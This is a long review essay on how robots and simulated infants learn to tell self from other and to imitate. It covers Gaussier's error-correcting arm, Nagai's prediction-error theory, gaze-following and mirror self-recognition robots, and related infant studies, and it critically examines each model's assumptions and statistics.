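*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a robot that learns in the opposite order to Nagai's, starting with self-other separation. The robot gets its joint angles and a camera image that shows two bodies, but nobody tells it which body is its own. During training, it learns that its current posture should match one of the bodies in the current image, and probably none of the bodies in images from other moments. After training, it picked out its own body more than 99.5% of the time, even when the other body was an identical robot in simulation. It then used the images of the body it had identified as its own to learn a three-dimensional model of how that body moves.

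Confusing self and other made this robot's model of its own body less accurate. Chen and colleagues swapped the two bodies in some of the training images and measured how well the robot's model overlapped with its real body, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.90 when every image was correct, 0.77 when 80% were correct, and 0.11 when half were correct. As the errors increased, a faint image of the other body began to appear in the robot's model of itself.

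This does not contradict the Osaka results, because the two robots learn different things. A robot learning the shape of its own body needs data that exclude other bodies, but to learn to connect its commands to other people's movements, it needs data that include them. Chen and colleagues' robot does go on to copy human postures, with an average error of 36 millimetres across 50 poses. However, the designers' program locates the person's hands and feet and converts their positions into targets for the robot's, so the robot does not learn for itself that a human hand corresponds to its own.

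## Robots that imitate by mistake, by seeking predictability or by being imitated

An earlier robot, like the Osaka robots, imitated because it confused itself with someone else. In 1998 Philippe Gaussier and colleagues in France described a wheeled robot that copied a person's path by following him. Andry, Gaussier and Nadel explain how this worked in *From Visuo-Motor Development to Low-level Imitation*. A person walking past the robot changed what its camera recorded. The program treated the change as an unforeseen movement of the robot itself and corrected for it, which made the robot follow the person.

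The mechanism depends on perceptual ambiguity, meaning that the robot's sensors do not distinguish its own movements from someone else's. Gaussier's group later used the same mechanism to make a robot arm copy gestures.

### Copying as error correction

The arm robot has a camera on a movable head and an arm with three working joints. Its vision program detects only movement and picks out the point that moves most. On a moving arm this is usually the hand, because the rotations of all the joints add up there. The program ignores shape, so it does not distinguish a human hand from a metal gripper.

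The robot first learns by motor babbling, while nobody else is moving, which joint angles put the end of its arm at which point in its visual field. Several postures can put it at the same point, so the program gives each point a small cluster of neurons that store different postures. For up-and-down movements, the program used 146 clusters of six neurons each. A coarse stage of 300 learning steps spread the clusters out, and a finer stage of 8,000 steps taught them the alternative postures.

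After this training, the program can convert the arm's sensed posture into the position of the robot's own hand in the visual field, P. It can then compare P with V, the position where it detects a hand. A built-in rule moves the arm to reduce the difference, much as a thermostat reduces the gap between the set and measured temperatures.

The invented numbers below show what happens when the hand in view belongs to a person. The arm corrects half of the mismatch at each step:

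P(t+1) = P(t) + ½ · (V(t) − P(t))

| Step | Seen angle V | Felt angle P | Mismatch V − P | Arm then moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 10° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 42° | 10° | +32° | +16° |
| 3 | 42° | 26° | +16° | +8° |
| 4 | 42° | 34° | +8° | +4° |
| 5 | 10° | 38° | −28° | −14° |
| 6 | 10° | 24° | −14° | −7° |

The person raises a hand at step 2 and lowers it at step 5, and the robot's arm follows each movement. The real controller is smoother. It represents the target as a hump of activity across a row of neurons and sets each joint's speed from the slope of the hump at the sensed position. The arm therefore slows as it nears the peak, where the slope is zero. To test this, Andry and colleagues switched off the camera and moved the stimulus directly from neuron 55 to neuron 105, a jump of 75° at 1.5° per neuron. The arm reached the new target to within 3°.

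The robot copies only if it mistakes the person's hand for its own. If it watches its own arm, V and P agree and there is nothing to correct, so the researchers turned its head 90° away from the arm, which left the person's hand as the main moving thing in view. The robot then reproduced vertical and horizontal strokes, squares and circles in real time, although the paper illustrates the copying without measuring its accuracy.

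Copying is a by-product of error correction here. The program stores nothing about another agent's body or goals, and it would presumably follow a swinging lamp just as readily. In *A Developmental Approach for low-level Imitations*, Andry, Gaussier and colleagues count this as a strength, arguing that a developing system can copy simple gestures without an internal model of the other. The robot also avoids much of the correspondence problem, because it reproduces the path of the hand and not the posture of the arm.

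The French robot learns its map alone but must confuse self and other every time it copies, whereas the Osaka robot in the blurred-vision model needs that confusion while learning. If the French robot could recognize that the hand was not its own, it would no longer treat the mismatch as an error, and it would stop copying unless its designers added another reason to copy. It therefore does not support Nagai's claim that the mapping survives self-other separation.

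Permanent confusion also makes it hard for a robot to act on its own while someone else is moving. In *Autonomous learning and reproduction of complex sequences*, Andry, Gaussier and Nadel added a network that learns to predict the next position in a repeated gesture. They tested it on a movable camera head because the arm had broken down. At first the robot just imitated. After several demonstrations (about 20 for the sequence up, right, left, down), its predictions became strong enough to drive the movement without a demonstration. But if the experimenter kept moving, the sight of his hand competed with the predictions and made the robot's behaviour unstable. He had to watch the robot's internal signals and stop at the right moment, because the robot could not switch by itself between copying and performing.

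In *A developmental approach of imitation to study the emergence of mirror neurons* (2011), De Rengervé, Andry and Gaussier later added a way of inhibiting action, which, together with sequence learning, let the robot reproduce a gesture some time after seeing it. They present the model as evidence that simple imitation can come before mirror neurons instead of depending on them. This is right if it means nobody wired in a link between the robot's movements and another's. But each cluster in the arm robot's map responds both to a hand seen at a certain point and to a felt posture that puts the robot's own arm there, so the learned map already has mirror-like units for hand positions.

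### Preferring what one can predict

In the blurred-vision model, the delay before a person responds is a problem that the blur hides. Takashi Minato, Dale Thomas, Yuichiro Yoshikawa and Hiroshi Ishiguro, also in Osaka, instead used the delay in *A model of the emergence of early imitation development* (2010). They simulated an infant interacting with a caregiver. The infant had to learn a "body mapping" from the movements it saw to motor commands, while also learning to tell its own movements from the caregiver's.

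The designers gave the simulated infant a predictability preference, a rule for choosing what to imitate based on how well it can predict the available movements. The infants learned to relate their commands to their own movements first, then to the caregiver's. The team had not programmed this order or divided the interaction into stages. In the journal version, *A Model to Explain the Emergence of Imitation Development*, Minato, Thomas and colleagues (2012) name two clues that help the infant build the mapping: how well it can predict a movement, and the delay between making a movement and seeing one that correlates with it.

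This order probably arises because an infant's hand moves at once and nearly every time she commands it, while her father's response comes late and sometimes not at all. A learner that prefers predictable events will therefore start with its own hand. Taken to an extreme, the same preference would keep it watching that hand forever. Minato and colleagues report that the development of imitation depends on the form of the preference, and they identify this form, rather than the delay, as an important factor in infant development.

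This model doesn't need self and other to look the same at first. Timing and predictability help the infant tell the two apart while the mapping is still forming. However, the order of development is weak evidence for the model, even though Minato and colleagues say that psychological studies support it. Keysers and Perrett's Hebbian account also starts with watching oneself, and the Osaka robots also learned their own gestures most easily.

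### Learning from being imitated

In *Robots Learn to Recognize Individuals from Imitative Encounters with People and Avatars* (2016), Boucenna, Cohen and colleagues, including Gaussier and Andrew Meltzoff, gave robots the experience of being imitated, which matters most in Heyes's theory. Meltzoff and Keith Moore had proposed that infants use imitation games to work out whether they have met a person before. The main aim was to test that proposal, so the robots had to recognize their partners as well as imitate them.

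The robot adopted one of five built-in postures at random, the partner copied it, and the program linked the camera image to the robot's posture. This phase lasted three minutes, and learning took less than two of them. Then the robot had to copy the partner.

The program does not locate the person in the image. It picks out corners and the ends of lines, cuts out a small view around each, and recruits a new neuron when a view resembles none it has stored. Many of these views show the background. To find the useful ones, the program uses the least-mean-squares rule, which in its standard form is

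change in weight = learning rate × activity of the view × (actual posture − predicted posture)

Suppose a lamp behind the partner is in view during all five postures. It doesn't help predict which posture the robot has taken. The partner's raised arm is in view mainly when the robot has raised its own, so its connection to that posture grows until the prediction is accurate. The paper calls the learning "Hebb conditioning", but a plain Hebbian rule would keep strengthening a connection after the prediction became accurate. Because the program learns from the prediction error, it is sensitive to contingency, as Heyes's theory requires.

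A second part of the program tracks the prediction error over time. When a new partner steps in, the error rises abruptly, which triggers the program to assign a neuron to that person. Boucenna and colleagues then showed the program 100 images of each partner in each of four conditions and counted how often the right neuron responded. The conditions differed in whether the images had been used in learning and whether they appeared in their original order or shuffled.

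| Experiment | Partners | Chance | Learned images, in order | Learned images, shuffled | New images, in order | New images, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nao, a small humanoid, with five body postures | 41 people | 2.4% | 81.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 2. Robot head with four emotional expressions and a neutral face | 25 adults | 4% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 86.0% | 77.9% |
| 3. Nao with body postures | 12 avatars | 8.3% | 93.1% | 84.1% | 89.6% | 84.7% |

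The partners in the first experiment were 15 typically developing children, 15 children with autism and 11 adults, and the program recognized the adults best. The third experiment tested whether the program relied on cues such as T-shirt colour. Its avatars were white figures that differed only in features such as arm length and head size, and the program still told them apart.

The percentages measure how well the robot recognized its partners. For the accuracy of its imitation, the paper relies on the group's earlier work. The percentages are also weaker evidence for Meltzoff and Moore's proposal than the paper suggests. The "new" images came from the same three-minute session as the learned ones, so the team never tested whether the robot could recognize someone on another day or after a haircut. The team also didn't include partners who moved without imitating, and the program might have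 recognized them just as well.

The robot head is the most interesting case for explaining where the mapping comes from, since blurred vision alone cannot explain facial imitation. When a partner copies the robot's expressions, the program needs only to register the partner's face and the robot's own motor state. The partner supplies the match, and nothing in the program resembles the inborn common code of Meltzoff's theory, even though he took part in the work. A partner who reliably answered a smile with a frown would presumably teach the robot to connect the two. How much suitable practice real parents provide is an empirical question.

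### Following another's gaze

*Emergence of Mirror Neurons in a Model of Gaze Following* (Triesch, Jasso and Deák, 2007) simulates an infant that learns to follow gaze, that is, to look where someone else is looking. The simulated infant learns by reinforcement, repeating actions that led to reward. The researchers noticed only after finishing the model that some of its units behaved like mirror neurons.

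The simulated infant sits facing a caregiver, with objects scattered around them. It receives 96 input signals: 64 give the visual interest, or saliency, of different places, 16 give the direction of the caregiver's head, and 16 give the direction of her eyes. It can shift its gaze to any of the 64 places, and its reward is the saliency of what it finds there. Objects become less interesting as it looks at them, which keeps its gaze moving. The caregiver looks at whatever interests her most at that moment.

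The designers supply all of this, but every connection starts at zero. The infant has to learn which gaze shifts pay off. After each one, the program calculates how much better things turned out than it had estimated:

δ = r + 0.2 · v(next) − v(now)

Here r is the reward and v is the estimated value of a situation. Suppose the caregiver has turned her head towards a toy that the infant has not noticed, and the infant happens to look there. If the toy gives a reward of 1 and both situations have an estimated value of 0.5, then δ = 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The program strengthens the connection from the caregiver's head direction to that gaze shift by

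0.005 × (1 − probability of the shift) × δ

If the probability was 0.1, it rises by 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0027. These small changes accumulated over 900,000 steps of about half a second each, or 125 hours. The caregiver was present for about half of that time.

By the end of learning, a unit for looking at a certain place was active both when the infant looked there and when it saw the caregiver look in that direction. A single direction of the caregiver's head typically activated several of these units, for different places along the caregiver's line of sight.

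The infant receives no image of its own head or eyes, so nothing it sees of itself resembles what it sees of the caregiver. Their movements also differ. When the two face each other and the caregiver turns to her right, the infant has to turn to its left to look at the same object. The two movements become linked because looking where she looks tends to be rewarding. She only has to look at things the infant also finds interesting; she does not have to imitate it.

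A salient object is enough to activate the model's units, unlike the grasping neurons in area F5, which typically do not respond to an object alone. The units respond more strongly if the caregiver is looking at the object too. The model also separates self from other from the start, because the caregiver's head and eyes have their own input channels. 河合 and colleagues object to mirror neuron models that receive separate visual input for self and other, because such models cannot explain how a learner comes to distinguish the two. The objection applies to this model too, although Triesch and colleagues did not set out to explain how the distinction is learned.

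Triesch and colleagues predict from the model that an animal rewarded for doing one action whenever another animal does a different one should develop "generalized" mirror neurons, which respond both when it does the first action and when it sees the second. They point out that self-observation or being imitated could not produce such neurons. Finding them would count against explanations based only on self-observation, but not against Heyes's theory, which also allows links between actions that don't match.

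In a second experiment, the team made the caregiver's face less interesting, to model the reduced interest in faces that researchers have reported in autism. Gaze following then emerged slowly or not at all, and the connections from her head and eyes to the gaze units became much weaker. Whether or not this is a good model of autism, it shows that a motive can come before the mapping, since the infant has to find the caregiver worth looking at before it can learn from her gaze. But her face is rewarding in the same way as a toy, and her welfare plays no part in the reward.

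### What each route requires

| Model | Must self and other look alike? | Must the partner imitate? | Is self-other indistinction needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andry and colleagues' arm robot | Yes, to a program that sees only movement | No | Yes, whenever the robot copies |
| Minato and colleagues' simulated infant | The stated clues are timing and predictability, not likeness | The partner's movements must correlate with the infant's | No |
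| Boucenna and colleagues' robots | No | Yes | No |
| Triesch and colleagues' simulated infant | No | No, but she must look at interesting things | No |

Since three of the four models need no indistinction, an infant's ability to imitate is not evidence that she once confused herself with other people. The models differ in what should disrupt imitation. A baby who imitates as the French arm robot does should stop once she realizes that the hand she sees is not hers. If she learned from being imitated, her imitation should depend on how much adults copy her, as Heyes predicts. If she learned from reward, she should learn to respond to another person's action when the response is rewarded, whether or not the two actions look alike.

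## Robots that use prediction to read others' goals and to recognise themselves

Minato and colleagues' simulated infant distinguished its own movements from the caregiver's partly by how well it could predict each. In her 2019 paper, Nagai builds a general theory of infancy on a similar idea. She proposes that infants learn to recognize themselves, reach for things, imitate and help through a single process of reducing prediction error.

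The predictor in this theory receives a copy of each motor command along with the sensory signals, and it estimates both for the next moment. Because its output has the same form as its input, it can use each estimate as its next input and so predict several steps ahead. It can also predict one sense from another, so the sight of a hand closing on a cup can produce an estimate of how the cup will feel.

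### Updating the predictor or acting

Suppose an infant's predictor expects that a command will move her hand 10 cm, but the hand moves only 6 cm. If she corrects half of the error after each attempt, she will expect 8 cm next time, then 7 cm, then 6.5 cm. She could instead keep her expectation and move her hand the remaining 4 cm.

In Nagai's account, an infant responds to prediction errors in two ways, depending on their source. When the errors come from the infant's own immature predictor, the infant updates the predictor and so learns to recognise its own body and to act towards goals. When the errors come from other people, the infant acts, which produces imitation and helping.

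But in this theory a young infant doesn't yet distinguish her own actions from another's, so she can't use the source of a prediction error to decide whether to update her predictions or act. If she sees a man fail to reach a cup, she could learn to expect that his arm stops short. That would remove her prediction error without helping him get the cup. Nagai writes that the two mechanisms are interlinked during development, but gives no rule for choosing between them.

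### Small errors for self, moderate errors for others

Once the predictor is well trained, its error for the infant's own body is near zero, because her body follows her commands closely. Other people are harder to predict, but they share her surroundings and have similar predictors, so their actions cause moderate errors. Nagai suggests that these moderate errors keep the infant interested in people. Objects switch between low and higher errors, since a toy is predictable while the infant is handling it and much less so otherwise.

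A robot can't identify itself by small prediction errors alone, because a wall is even easier to predict than its hand. Predicting the hand, unlike the wall, requires knowing the motor command. The invented errors below, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate this difference.

| What the infant sees | Error when the predictor has her command | Error when it does not | Improvement from having it |
|---|---|---|---|
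| Her own hand | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A toy she is shaking | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Her father's hand | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the infant used only the first column of errors, she would count the wall as part of herself. The last column separates her hand and the toy from everything else. Nagai's theory can use this difference because its predictor learns how actions change sensations, but the theory sets no threshold between a small error and a moderate one. The threshold would also have to change with age, because an infant's first reaches are jerky and hard to predict, while she may soon predict her father's nightly wave quite well.

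Nagai applies the same reasoning to autism. She suggests that autistic people tolerate prediction errors either less or more than others do, and so learn different predictors. Each group would then find the other hard to predict, so the social difficulty would come from the difference between the groups, not from autistic people themselves. She describes this part of the theory as speculative.

### Predicting where a reach will end

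One experiment that Nagai reviews concerns the goals of a robot's own actions. A neural network learned to move a two-jointed arm to either of two targets, along a straight path or one of two wavy ones. After 10,000 rounds of training, it reached the right target but did not reproduce the path. After 200,000, it also reproduced the path. Nagai's explanation is that choosing the wrong target causes a larger error than taking the wrong path, so learning removes that error first. If so, the network should learn the path before the target when the waves are large and the targets are close together. The network learned only from joint angles and did not observe anyone else.

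Copete, Nagai and Asada (2016), in *Motor development facilitates the prediction of others' actions through sensorimotor predictive learning*, studied how a robot could predict the goals of other people's actions. A simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, learned to reach for three objects. At each moment the robot received a camera image compressed to 30 numbers, three touch signals and four joint angles from its left arm.

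The predictor was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The input was 1,110 numbers covering 30 successive moments, and the middle layer had 30 neurons. To reproduce the input from so few neurons, the network has to learn which sights, touches and joint angles go together. The designers guided the robot's arm through the movements, so it did not work out how to reach by itself.

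When the robot watches a reach, it receives only the image. The network estimates the missing touch signals and joint angles from what accompanied similar images during the robot's own reaches. It then predicts the next moment, uses that prediction to predict the one after, and continues for up to 20 steps. If the predicted touch signals change abruptly, the program takes that moment as the goal of the action. A prediction counted as correct if the program first found a goal before the hand touched the object and the predicted image was close to the real one.

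The team ran the experiment 13 times, each time with new random weights and 15 stages of learning. In each stage the network trained on six reaches, two for each object, and then watched six. At first the network usually predicted no touch. By the last stage it was correct 58% of the time, about eight frames before contact in a reach of roughly 40 frames.

To test whether motor signals helped, the team repeated the experiment with the joint angles set to zero. In the last stage, the network was then correct about 10 percentage points less often. Copete and colleagues conclude that motor signals improved the predictions, but their direct comparison of the two conditions was not significant (F(2,72) = 0.78). F compares the variation between conditions with the variation among repetitions, and chance alone produces values around 1.

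They then tested each condition separately. The rates of correct, incorrect and missing predictions differed significantly with joint angles but not without them. The team takes this as confirmation that motor signals helped, but the separate tests cannot show that the conditions differ from each other. For example, if one coin lands heads 61 times in 100 throws and another 59 times, only the first differs significantly from a fair coin at the usual 5% threshold, but this doesn't show that the first coin is more biased.

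Even a significant difference would have shown only that joint angles are useful, because the network without them still learned what the robot's own reaches looked like and when they ended in touch. To test whether doing an action helps a robot more than watching one, the team would have needed a robot that learned only by watching.

The experiment also avoids the correspondence problem by assuming that the observer and the actor share the same viewpoint. The robot's task was therefore close to watching a recording of its own reach without the touch signals and joint angles. Copete and colleagues state this assumption and leave different viewpoints to future work. They also found in informal tests that the model needed improvement before it could handle goals in new positions.

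Other groups have continued to study how robots represent goals. *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation* (2026) examines the extent to which the modality-blending network that Seker and colleagues used for their simulated arm forms distinct representations of different actions without supervision.

### Infants who can grasp and infants who can predict

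The iCub experiment is modelled on an infant study from Kyoto University. In *Developmental correspondence between action prediction and motor ability in early infancy*, Kanakogi and Itakura (2011) tested 12 infants at each of 4, 6, 8 and 10 months of age, and 12 adults. They showed them videos of a hand grasping one of two toys, the back of a hand coming to rest on a toy, or a mechanical claw grasping one. An eye tracker recorded whether the participants' gaze reached the toy before the hand or claw did. The infants then had a chance to grasp a ball themselves.

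Eleven of the twelve 4-month-olds could not grasp the ball, while eleven of the twelve infants in each older group could grasp it with one hand. Infants began to predict grasps at the same age. From 6 months, they looked at the toy before the grasping hand reached it, whereas the 4-month-olds looked too late in all three kinds of video. The older infants did not reliably look at the toy before the back of the hand reached it, and they looked at it only after the claw had arrived.

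Among 31 infants, those who grasped better also tended to look ahead to the goal of the grasping hand sooner, even after adjusting for age (r = 0.41). Kanakogi and Itakura conclude that predicting an action "requires" the ability to perform it. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a third factor, such as attention to hands, could improve both abilities. It is also unclear whether the correlation is specific to grasping. The correlation for the back of the hand was 0.29, which was not significant, but with so few infants, the difference from 0.41 could easily be due to chance.

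The adults anticipated the claw's movement as early as the hand's, although a claw is not part of the human body. This is a problem for a strict version of the claim, in which prediction requires a closely matching movement of one's own. Kanakogi and Itakura suggest that adults may simulate the claw's movement with their own motor system or draw on their experience with tools. These explanations are plausible, but they allow prediction without such a close match.

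The robot resembles the infants less than their learning curves suggest. Researchers measured the infants' grasping and prediction separately, but Copete and colleagues define the robot's motor development as the fall in the network's error on the robot's own reaches. The same network makes the predictions about others, so if it learns anything useful, both measures will improve together. The team also never showed the robot a claw or the back of a hand, so the model does not reproduce the most informative part of the infant results. The model's shared viewpoint is less artificial than it sounds, though, because the hand in the infants' videos entered from the bottom of the screen and moved upward, roughly as an infant's own hand would.

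### Does acting first change what a robot notices?

The Osaka group had modelled a different infant study a year earlier. In that 2005 study, Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave some 3-month-olds mittens that helped them make contact with objects. Afterwards, these infants looked longer when an actor reached for a new object than when she reached for the same object along a new path. Infants without this experience looked equally long at both.

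In *Motor Experience Alters Action Perception Through Predictive Learning of Sensorimotor Information*, Baraglia, Copete and colleagues (2015) had a simulated iCub make 500 reaches before it watched someone else make 500. A second version only watched. The team assumed that a robot, like an infant, attends most to events that are neither too easy nor too hard to predict, and modelled interest as a bell curve peaking at a medium prediction error. The robot that had reached first made more moderate errors when it began to watch. In the test, its error for the new object was the closest to the peak, which the team compares to the infants' longer looks.

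The comparison depends on how the designers set the curve. They placed its peak at half of 0.365, the largest average error that the watching-only robot made, so that robot necessarily began where interest was lower. The curve is also so wide that an error of 0 or 0.365 gets about 97% of the maximum interest. The model can reproduce the order of the infants' preferences, but such small differences would hardly explain why the infants looked noticeably longer. The team chose the width for illustration and writes that more data are needed on the curve.

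The robot that reached first had also seen 500 more reaches, and towards both objects, whereas the watching-only robot had seen reaches towards only one before the test. Baraglia and colleagues partly acknowledge this confound and recommend giving the watching-only robot extra visual experience in future experiments. As in the later study, the robot's arm and the arm it watched started from the same place and followed similar paths. The designers also gave the network the target object of each of the robot's own reaches, so it did not have to learn that reaches have goals.

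### Estimating whether an action is one's own

The iCub models use what a robot has learned about its own actions to interpret someone else's, but they don't have to determine whose action it is. Kahl and Kopp (2018) address that problem in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction* with a program that writes digits. The program learned from ten recordings of each digit, all written by one person. It uses the same internal units to represent a digit whether it is writing the digit or watching it being written.

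The program keeps a running estimate of agency, the sense that an action is one's own. For each stroke, it compares what it sees with the shape and timing it intended:

match = shape match × exp( −(timing error)² / 2π² )

new estimate = old estimate + K · (match − old estimate), with K = F / (F + π)

Here π is the program's precision, or confidence, and F measures how badly the input fits the program's predictions. If the shape match is 0.9 and the timing term is 0.8, the overall match is 0.72. With an old estimate of 0.2 and K at 0.5, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.2) = 0.46. If the overall match for the next stroke is only 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.28. The program has no cut-off above which it classifies an action as its own.

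In one test, the program wrote a 9 and saw what it had written, and the estimate rose quickly to a high level. In another, it wrote a 1 but saw a 3. The estimate rose at first, because the two digits begin similarly, but stayed at about 0.2 once they diverged. The model always gives the same result for the same input, so each test was run only once, and the results don't show how often the model would be wrong.

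The task was easier than telling two people apart in real life. Kahl and Kopp assumed that the program had already converted any movement it saw into its own frame of reference, which solved the correspondence problem in advance. They also supplied a signal that specified the program's intended digit. Their tests showed that the program could detect false feedback about its own action, but they did not test whether it could keep track of its own writing and another person's at the same time.

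### Recognizing oneself in a mirror

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used a physical robot, TIAGo, which has one arm with seven joints. Its program accumulates evidence that the robot is causing the movement it sees. It does not use appearance. It finds the largest moving patch in the camera image and asks whether the patch is where the robot's hand should appear, and whether it moves in a direction that fits the current command. At each step, the evidence changes by

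−½ (eᵀΣ⁻¹e + ln det Σ + n ln 2π) + ln p(contingent)

where e is the distance between the predicted and the actual position, Σ is the expected spread of that distance, n is the number of dimensions, and p(contingent) is the probability that the movement depends on the command. If e is half the expected spread and p is 0.9, the terms that vary come to −0.125 − 0.105 = −0.23. If e is three times the spread and p is 0.1, they come to −4.5 − 2.3 = −6.8, so one such step counts heavily against "self". The program converts the total into a smoothed probability, and the robot recognizes itself when this is high enough.

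Before the test, the robot had learned how its waving arm changes the image, but it had never seen a mirror, so it failed to predict where its reflected hand would appear. After it trained on the reflection for about ten seconds, its errors fell. It recognized itself in all 100 trials, 10 at each of 10 positions in front of the mirror, with irregular pauses between its movements. It also recognized that a similar robot making the same movements at different times was not itself, and neither was a person trying to copy it.

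The person failed to fool the robot because human copying involves small delays and differences. Lanillos and colleagues accept that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronized partner for itself. A delay helps the robot classify a movement as someone else's, whereas in Heyes's theory a parent's slightly late imitation helps the infant link the parent's movement to her own. The robot also can't handle a scene in which it and someone else both move, since the program follows only one moving patch.

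The classic mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced for chimpanzees in 1970, requires more. The experimenter secretly marks the subject's face and watches whether the subject uses the mirror to find the mark. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) had Nao robots learn to predict their own reflected faces. A coloured mark then caused a large prediction error, and the robot reached for the mark. Here the error indicates something new on the robot's own face rather than an "other", so the meaning of a large error depends on what the robot already takes the image to be. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the robot already identifies the reflection as its own, and they taught it to reach by guiding its arm to marks by hand.

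*Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) puts an agent in a simulated room with a mirror and has it find both its body and the reflections. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, Cebrian (2025) connected a language model that also handles images and other sensor data to a mobile robot, to investigate whether it could develop self-recognition from experience. Chen and colleagues' 2026 humanoid overcomes the earlier limit to a single moving patch by matching its posture to one of two bodies in view.

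*MirrorBench* (2026), a simulated mirror test for models that handle both text and images, criticizes earlier robot tests for simplifying the task or giving the robot strong prior knowledge. This criticism applies to both of the 2020 robots. Current robots may not cope with reflections. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) tests general-purpose robot control programs on handling objects near mirrors and reports in its subtitle that a simple mirror "breaks" them.

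### Does the mapping survive, or does the robot only label signals?

A robot that can find itself in a mirror may lack a self-other mapping. Lanillos and colleagues' program trained only on movements that depended on the robot's own commands, so it learned nothing from the other robot. Nagai's blurred-vision robot acquired its mapping because it grouped a partner's movements with similar movements of its own, even when the partner was not imitating it.

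Yet a partner's hand sometimes drew the mirror robot's arm into movements that looked like imitation. The program was shifting its estimate of its own hand's position towards the hand it saw, much as the French arm robot did. One level of the program had classified the hand as not its own, while another still processed it as its own. So the robot could still copy after separating self from other, but the copying came from this remaining confusion rather than from a learned mapping that had outlasted the confusion.

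Kahl and Kopp's program does have a mapping, because its designers gave it the same units for seeing and writing. The agency estimate is an additional number that leaves these units unchanged. Kahl and Kopp themselves raise the criticism that this is little more than "a kind of tagging". They hope that a larger model will use the tag to track its own and others' beliefs. The tag alone does not stop the program from copying what it sees. The program would still automatically act out strongly predicted movements, so the designers added a gate that opens only for an intended action.

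Nagai's theory is more ambitious, since the same learning is supposed to produce both the separation and the mapping. But continued learning could undo the mapping, as it would in the simplified blurred-vision model. Suppose an infant can now tell her father's arm from her own, and she raises her arm after only 5 of every 100 times he raises his. A predictor that keeps learning from these occasions will come to predict that she will not raise hers, which is correct 95% of the time. The mapping would predict that she will, and would usually be wrong.

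To deal with this problem in their 2015 model, Baraglia and colleagues switched off learning in the motor part of the network while the robot watched someone else, so that it would not "unlearn" what it had acquired by acting. In the 2016 model, the network did not train on the reaches it watched, and in the blurred-vision model, the new clusters inherited the old connections. The designers protected the mapping in all three models; minimizing prediction error alone did not preserve it. Unless her parents' imitation kept renewing the mapping, an infant's brain would also need to protect it, perhaps by ignoring motor errors while she is still.

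## What infants show about early self-other confusion and imitation

Nagai and her colleagues assume that infants, like the Osaka robots, start out unable to tell whose arm they are seeing. Psychologists were arguing about whether this is true of infants long before anyone built the robots.

### A touch on the cheek

In the first half of the twentieth century, Jean Piaget and Henri Wallon both held that babies begin life without a boundary between themselves and the world. Piaget, who relied largely on observations of his own three children, thought that infants build this boundary gradually by acting on things. Wallon emphasized emotion more and described a baby who is at first merged with her caregivers.

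Later experiments found that newborns make at least some distinctions of this kind. When something touches a newborn's cheek, she often turns towards it with her mouth open, which helps her find the breast. In 1997 Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos compared how often newborns did this when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek and when their own hand happened to brush it. The babies turned almost three times as often towards the experimenter's finger. A baby who touches her own face feels it in both her cheek and her hand, and she has also just sent the command that moved her arm. Another person's finger gives her only the feeling in her cheek.

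In 2013 Maria Laura Filippetti and colleagues showed newborns a video of a paintbrush stroking another baby's cheek while an experimenter stroked the newborns' cheeks, either in time with the video or out of step with it. The newborns looked longer when the strokes matched, but only if the face on the screen was upright. Babies can therefore detect, within days of birth, that a touch they see on a face coincides with a touch they feel on their own.

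Neither experiment shows that a newborn thinks of herself as one person among others. A reflex that weakens whenever the baby's own movement causes the touch would explain the first result even if the baby had no idea of a self. But the blurred-vision theory depends only on whether babies represent their own movements and other people's as the same thing, and in the case of touch they evidently don't.

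### Crying when another baby cries

Newborns in a nursery often start crying when one of them does. The older explanation is that a baby mistakes the other's distress for her own. Grace Martin and Russell Clark tested this in 1982 by playing recorded cries to babies about a day old. Calm babies tended to cry when they heard another newborn's cry, but not when they heard their own. Babies who were already crying tended to stop when they heard their own cry and to continue when they heard another's. In 1999 Marco Dondi and colleagues also found that newborns' faces showed more distress at another baby's cry than at their own.

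Babies have responded differently to their own cries and to another baby's. If they mistook the other baby's cry for their own, they should have responded to both in the same way, so contagious crying is poor evidence for self-other confusion. The difference doesn't prove that babies recognize their own voices as their own, since they might just have been more used to them.

Infants' crying in response to another baby's cries may not be good evidence of emotional contagion. Ted Ruffman and colleagues argued in 2017 that infants might cry because the noise is unpleasant, without taking on the other baby's emotion. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how infants react to crying and to other sounds they dislike just as much.

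The results are also difficult for learning accounts to explain. A baby hears herself every time she cries, so Hebbian learning should connect the sound of her own cry to the command for crying more strongly than any other sound. Yet her own recorded cry was the one that didn't make her cry. Perhaps a day of crying is too little practice, or a recording sounds too different from her voice as she hears it through the bones of her head. Still, anyone who extends the Hebbian account to sound has to explain why hearing her own cry doesn't keep a baby crying.

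### How blurred is a baby's vision?

The robot papers rely on evidence that young infants' vision has low resolution in both space and time. The low spatial resolution is well established. In tests with striped patterns, a newborn can make out about one pair of dark and light stripes per degree of visual angle, compared with about 30 for an adult. At 30 cm, the finest stripes a newborn can see are between 2 and 3 mm wide.

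The robot's early vision was much worse than a newborn's. If its camera covered 60 degrees across 640 pixels, one degree was about 11 pixels. The model's blur is 640 pixels wide at ψ = 0 and still 33 pixels wide, or about 3 degrees, at ψ = 0.95, the last stage before full maturity. By this measure, a newborn's vision corresponds to a point near the end of the robot's development. The comparison is rough, because newborns also have trouble seeing faint contrasts and don't look steadily at one place. But poor acuity alone would not make a father's arm on one side of the cot look like the baby's own arm on the other.

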